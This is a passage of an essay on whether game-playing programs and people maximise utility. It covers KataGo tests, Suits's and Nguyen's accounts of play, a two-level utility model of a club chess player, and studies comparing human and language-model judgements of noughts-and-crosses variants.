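To test whether a Go program maximises a utility function, researchers have to choose the function before seeing the moves it is supposed to explain. The function should then predict the program's moves in new positions better than other utility functions do, and better than a model of the program's usual move patterns.

Positions in which two moves are both certain to win can't show whether a program cares about anything besides winning. A program that cares only about winning is indifferent between the moves, and even if it always took the larger win, it could be using the margin only to break ties. The quiet and active moves in the earlier table make a better test, because the larger win comes with a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower. A program that regularly accepts the lower chance cares about something besides winning, provided that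 its own estimates of the chances agree with the table.

To test whether a program chooses moves for their consequences or from habit, a tester could use positions where the most natural move loses and a less obvious one wins. The policy network alone would usually choose the natural move. If the full program finds the winning move, and finds it more often with a longer search, its estimates of the consequences are affecting its choice.

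*Analysing KataGo* (2024) provides part of such a test. It compares KataGo with an exact solver, a program that can prove the result of a position under perfect play. It also examines how the network and the amount of search affect KataGo's choices. KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against the solver on a set of positions with known perfect play. The standard of success was fixed in advance, so KataGo could fail, as it did in the other 9.2% of matches.

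Those failures alone don't show that KataGo has a different goal. If they disappear when it searches longer, they were probably calculation errors. If it keeps giving up a win after the search has correctly worked out the result of every move, it isn't maximising its chance of winning. Under KataGo's formula, the bonus for points is too small to make any loss better than a win, so KataGo should keep the win once the search has worked out those results.

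## Players who want a good game more than a win

People don't publish their objectives as Wu published KataGo's, and they often don't behave as if they only want to win. Suppose Ruth plays casual games at a chess club. She tries hard to win each game, but she looks for opponents of her own strength and wouldn't cheat even if she were certain nobody would find out.

Suppose there are no draws, and Ruth beats an equal opponent 50% of the time and a beginner 95% of the time. If she secretly used a phone for help, she would also beat the equal opponent 95% of the time. She chooses the fair game against the equal opponent, although it has the lowest expected utility of the three options if a win is worth 1 to her and a loss 0.

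She might still be maximising wins over the long run. Hard games are good practice, so she could be giving up wins now to win more later. She might also doubt that the phone would stay secret. But these explanations fail if she would make the same choices in the last game of her life. Many players probably would, so their utility has to include something besides winning.

### Rules that make winning harder

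The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known account of playing a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978). A player tries to bring about some state of affairs, such as a ball in a hole, while following rules that forbid the easiest means, such as carrying the ball there by hand. She accepts those rules because they make the activity possible. Suits's short version, quoted in Moontower Meta's reading notes *Agency as Art*, is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In ordinary work, by contrast, someone who values a result for itself will usually take the most efficient route to it.

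In chess, the state of affairs is an arrangement of pieces in which the enemy king can't escape. Ruth could produce one by moving the pieces around while her opponent is away from the board, but she values it only if she gets there by legal moves.

Suits distinguished players, who pursue a game's goal and obey its rules, from cheats, triflers and spoilsports. A cheat pursues the goal but ignores the rules. A trifler obeys the rules without pursuing the goal, perhaps because he is arranging his pawns in a pretty pattern. A spoilsport cares about neither the rules nor the goal.

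He also thought that a cheat can't really win, because winning means reaching the goal within the rules. If he is right, Ruth can't win by using her phone, and even a pure win maximiser would leave it in her bag. But the cheat still gets a win on the club's results sheet, so the advice to a player who "only wants to win" depends on whether she means winning within the rules or being recorded as the winner. Neither meaning explains why Ruth avoids beginners, whom she can beat without cheating.

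### Trying to win for the sake of the struggle

In *Games and the art of agency* (2019), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can take on a goal temporarily for the sake of the experience of pursuing it. He calls this striving play, and distinguishes it from achievement play, in which a player pursues the win because she values winning. A striving player reverses the usual order of motivation by adopting an end for the sake of the means.

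She still has to want to win while playing. Nguyen describes his first game of Sign, in which the players invent a sign language. His group already had signs for "home", "love" and "parents", and he found that he could forget the story and become absorbed in communicating.

In *Précis of Games*, Nguyen says that the designer sets the goal through the scoring system and the conditions for winning, and players adopt it temporarily. After the game, Ruth shakes hands and no longer cares about trapping her opponent's king. The philosopher Camp quotes Nguyen's test for whether such a goal is disposable: a person can get rid of it without serious damage to her lasting values or her sense of who she is. Ruth can easily do this, but a professional who has spent twenty years trying to become world champion might not be able to.

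Players don't always manage to drop the goal. Someone who starts avoiding good opponents to protect her rating now uses the scoring system to choose her games as well as her moves. Nguyen calls this danger value capture and devotes a chapter of *Games* to it.

In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), Nguyen uses what he calls stupid games to answer sceptics who might doubt that striving play exists, since people could simply like both winning and having fun. In Twister, for example, players stretch their hands and feet across coloured spots until somebody falls over. The fall is the funny part, but only if everyone was trying to stay up. It wouldn't be funny if a player who only wanted to fall lay down at once.

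Camp objects that goals of this kind aren't especially unusual. People take up knitting, kickboxing or cooking for their health or for company, and then concentrate on the activity itself. She reports Nguyen's reply that striving play often requires more than turning one's attention away from the underlying purpose. The objection seems fair, since a knitter can also care about a scarf that she doesn't need. But it matters little for utility theory, because if knitters have temporary goals too, a model that ignores such goals will misdescribe knitters as well as players.

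Ruth may instead be an achievement player with high standards, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. Trapping a wooden king is trivial in itself, but overcoming a difficult challenge can be worth something. Beating an equal would then be an achievement, beating a beginner would hardly be one, and winning with a phone's help would not be one at all. This explanation predicts both of her habits without assuming that she adopts a temporary goal.

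We can tell the explanations apart by asking Ruth whether she would rather lose a close game to an equal or beat a beginner in fifteen moves. If she values only achievements, a failed attempt is worth nothing to her, so she should take the easy win if it has any value at all. A striving player can prefer the loss. I expect most club players are a mixture of the two, so their answers may depend on how close the game was and what mood they were in.

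### Describing the outcomes more finely

The obvious fix is to treat different kinds of win as different outcomes. Suppose Ruth would rather lose to an equal than beat a beginner, and her utilities are as follows.

| Option | Chance of winning | Utility of winning | Utility of losing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opponent, fair play | 50% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Beginner, fair play | 95% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.485 |
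| Equal opponent, with the phone | 95% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.095 |

Ruth's actual choices now maximise her expected utility. Her preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Once she is playing a fair game against an equal, her expected utility is $0.6 + 0.4p$, where $p$ is her chance of winning. This rises with $p$, so she also tries hard to win.

With six outcomes, the two-outcome simplification no longer applies. Somebody has to find the four utilities between the best and the worst by asking Ruth about gambles, and her attitude to risk matters again.

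A worse problem appears if she values a hard-fought win more than an easy one. On move six, her equal opponent leaves his queen where she can take it for nothing. Taking it gives her a 98% chance of an easy win, which we can value at 0.7. If she pretends not to notice, she has a 55% chance of a hard-fought win. Her expected utilities are

$$\text{take the queen: } 0.98(0.7) + 0.02(0.6) = 0.698,$$
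$$\text{leave it: } 0.55(1) + 0.45(0.6) = 0.82.$$

On these numbers, she should leave the queen alone. But a club player who tries hard to win takes it, even if she is a little disappointed that the game ends so soon. Her preference for a good game explains her choice of opponent, but it would give the wrong move if she applied it at the board.

One could add another outcome, "won after deliberately ignoring a free queen", and give it a low utility. This is somewhat plausible psychologically, because her opponent would be insulted and the struggle would be fake. But each move that doesn't fit the model may need another outcome, and with enough of them some utility function fits any behaviour, so the description rules nothing out.

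### One utility for games and another for moves

Nguyen's account suggests giving Ruth two utility functions. The outer one ranks whole games by how much she values playing them, and she uses it to choose opponents, rules and evenings. The inner one gives a win 1 and a loss 0, and she uses it to choose moves. If $g$ is a game and $\pi$ a way of playing it legally, then

$$\pi_g = \arg\max_{\pi} P_g(\text{win}\mid\pi), \qquad g^* = \arg\max_{g} U(g,\pi_g).$$

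The first expression is the strategy with the highest chance of winning game $g$. The second is the game she likes best, given that she will play it that way.

If Ruth wants a good game more than a win, she chooses an opponent of equal strength, puts her phone away and takes his queen when she can. If he keeps losing his queen, she finds a stronger opponent or gives him a stronger starting position. Similarly, strategy game players who discover that massing cheap archers on high ground beats every interesting army mass archers in that session. Afterwards, if the game has become dull, they change its rules or play something else.

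The two-outcome simplification also holds again at the inner level, because only the chance of winning matters when choosing a move. But the model now needs a rule for when a player sets the inner goal aside. If Ruth's opponent seems to be having a heart attack, she should call an ambulance, even though her inner utility only gives her a reason to keep playing for a win.

Suppose she abandons the inner goal whenever doing so would raise her outer expected utility by more than some amount $c$. Leaving the queen would have raised it by 0.122. If $c$ is zero, she leaves the queen, and the two levels become one. If $c$ is very large, she keeps playing through the heart attack. Setting $c$ to 0.2 would probably give a sensible result in both cases, but neither utility function determines that value.

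Another possible rule is that the outer utility determines only whether a player starts, continues or stops, not which legal move they play. This fits competitive players quite well, but not a father who plays weak moves so that his daughter can win. Suits might call him a trifler, since he follows the rules without pursuing the goal, but it would be odd to count his moves as mistakes in a theory of what he wants.

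The two-level model also requires Ruth to act against her outer utility at times, since she passes up any gain smaller than $c$. She has a reason to accept this if constantly checking whether she is in a real struggle would prevent her from having one. In that case, the 0.82 for leaving the queen was too high, because a game she kept close on purpose isn't the close game she wanted.

### Judging games before playing them

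Ruth can use an outer utility only if she can judge a game before playing it. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, tested how people do this. They wrote 121 variants of noughts and crosses with different boards and rules for winning. In some variants, three in a row loses. In others, one player gets two pieces on the first turn or can't win along a diagonal.

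Each of 484 people judged ten variants and the ordinary game. They read the rules, thought for at least a minute and could try out moves on a blank board, but they had no opponent. One group estimated the chance of a draw, $D$, and the first player's share $F$ of the games that weren't drawn. Counting a win for the first player as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, these give a predicted payoff of

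$$(1-D)(2F-1).$$

If someone expects 40% of games to end in a draw and the first player to win 70% of the rest, the first player's expected payoff is $0.6 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.24$. The other group rated how fun each game would be, from 0 to 100.

Zhang and colleagues compared the predicted payoffs with those from simulated players who look only one move ahead. A simulated player gives each legal move the value

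$$V = 2^{n_1} + 2^{n_2} + 2^{1-d},$$

where $n_1$ is the length of the line that the move builds, $n_2$ is the length of the opponent's line that it blocks, with some small adjustments, and $d$ is the distance from the centre. The player then picks a move with probability proportional to $e^V$. A move that makes a line of three is therefore about 55 times as likely as one that makes a line of two, if they are otherwise the same and neither wins. The model estimates the payoff by letting two such players play a few games against each other, some of them unfinished.

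The payoffs from these simulations explained 86% of the variation between games in people's predictions ($R^2 = 0.86$). *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar analysis with 238 people judging payoffs and 246 judging fun. These add up to 484, so the two papers probably use the same judgements and shouldn't count as independent evidence. The later version of the model plays only six games for each simulated person, each to the end.

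| Simulated players | Fit to people's predicted payoffs ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| One move ahead | 0.81 |
| About five moves ahead | 0.65 |
| Near-perfect, with a very large search | 0.60 |
| Random moves | 0.47 |

Responses from one half of the participants predicted those from the other half with an $R^2$ of 0.82, so the first model did about as well as any model could. People seem to imagine a few games between players who want to win but don't look far ahead.

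Collins and colleagues then used the same simulations to predict fun. They measured game length and balance, which is highest when each side wins half the games and none are drawn. They also measured how often the simulated player beats a random one, as a sign that the game rewards thinking. Together these measures explained 57% of the variation in fun, out of about 60% that was explainable. A game one standard deviation more balanced than another was about 9 points more fun, and the same difference in reward for thinking added about 4 points. Longer games were more fun up to a point.

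### How much fun depends on winning

On a 5×5 board where two in a row wins, the first player wins on her second move. On average, people estimated the first player's payoff in this game at 0.99, and most thought it wouldn't be much fun. The game rated most fun used the same board, but a player who made three in a row lost.

These ratings don't quite show that people would give up wins for fun, because nobody told the raters who would go first. If a player is equally likely to have either side, her chance of winning is

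$$(1-D)\left[\tfrac12 F + \tfrac12(1-F)\right] = \tfrac12(1-D).$$

With the first player's advantage cancelled out, the chance of winning a game without draws is always a half. Someone who cares only about winning should therefore be indifferent between a lopsided game and a balanced one, but the raters were not. Part of the effect of balance may come from draws, since a person who values a draw at less than half a win already has a reason to avoid games that often end in draws. Fun also varied with the length of the game, which has no obvious connection with the chance of winning.

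Zhang and colleagues also asked people to invent a fun game. Most people invented a game they judged fair, even though they were free to design one that the first player always won.

In a later experiment that set fun against winning, Collins and colleagues had 302 people play some of the games against one another for a bonus of 50 cents per win and nothing for a draw or a loss. Players could offer draws, and their opponents accepted 83 of 142 offers. Accepting made no financial sense for a player with any chance of winning, but it did save time.

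People were more likely to play on if their position was good, if the game would end soon, or if other people had rated that game as fun. The published coefficients imply that a fun rating 20 points higher affected the decision to continue about as much as 6 cents more in expected bonus, and each extra move about as much as half a cent less. So there is something like a rate of exchange between fun and winning, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, because the analysis was exploratory, used only 142 decisions, and treated a loss as costing 50 cents when it really cost no more than a draw.

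Comparing people with language models is another way to separate the value of a game from its appeal. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, put the same questions to several models and compared the answers with the human judgements. For the 78 games with an estimated payoff under perfect play, people's predictions matched the estimates with an $R^2$ of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for OpenAI's o1, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5. The models' answers moved closer to people's from o1 to o3 but further away with GPT-5, because people don't foresee perfect play.

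In one variant on a 5×5 board, three in a row wins but the first player can't use diagonals. People's average payoff was almost exactly zero, which means an even game. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, always rated the game a certain win for the first player. If Ruth and an equal opponent would each win about half the time, they can have a good game whatever a perfect player would do. In the 2025 study, simulations that looked one move ahead also predicted fun better than deeper ones. An outer utility should therefore use the winning chances of the people who will actually play.

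The language models were less consistent about fun, and more advanced models weren't reliably closer to people's ratings. Where the models' written reasoning was available, strategy and challenge nearly always appeared in it. Balance, the best single predictor of people's ratings, appeared less often, from 48% of cases for Llama 3.1 to 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages are rough because o3 classified the reasoning.

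### Enjoying play and enjoying risk

Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that their axioms exclude a "utility of gambling". Suppose a gambler values a chance $p$ of winning at $p + 0.1$ whenever the result is in doubt, but values a certain win at 1. She then prefers a 95% chance of winning, worth 1.05, to a certain win. The axioms forbid this preference if a win and a loss are the only outcomes.

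Ruth has the same kind of preference. If her opponent doesn't turn up, she wins by default, but she would rather have played him with a 50% chance of losing. If he turned up and proposed tossing a coin for the result, she would refuse, although the coin offers the same chance of winning and the same risk. She wants the game because she enjoys playing, not because she enjoys gambling. Her preference is consistent with the axioms if "won by default" and "won after a game" are described as different outcomes.

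Part of the enjoyment does come from doubt, however, and this part is harder to fit into the model. To measure the utility of "a win that was in doubt until the last move", Ruth would have to imagine having it for certain, which is hard because she would have to know that she was going to win while also not knowing it. She could perhaps imagine that somebody else knew the result in advance, but then she would be comparing a rather strange story with a gamble.

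In an appendix to the 1947 edition of their book, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that a theory allowing for a utility of gambling would probably have to drop the assumption that a lottery in several stages is equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances. They hoped that somebody would find such a theory, but expected the mathematics to be difficult.

Two friends could toss a coin to decide who goes first in the 5×5 game where two in a row wins, or they could play a balanced game without draws. Each friend has a 50% chance of winning either way, so this rule makes the two evenings equivalent if only the result counts. But in the 5×5 game, the coin toss settles who wins before anyone has placed a piece.
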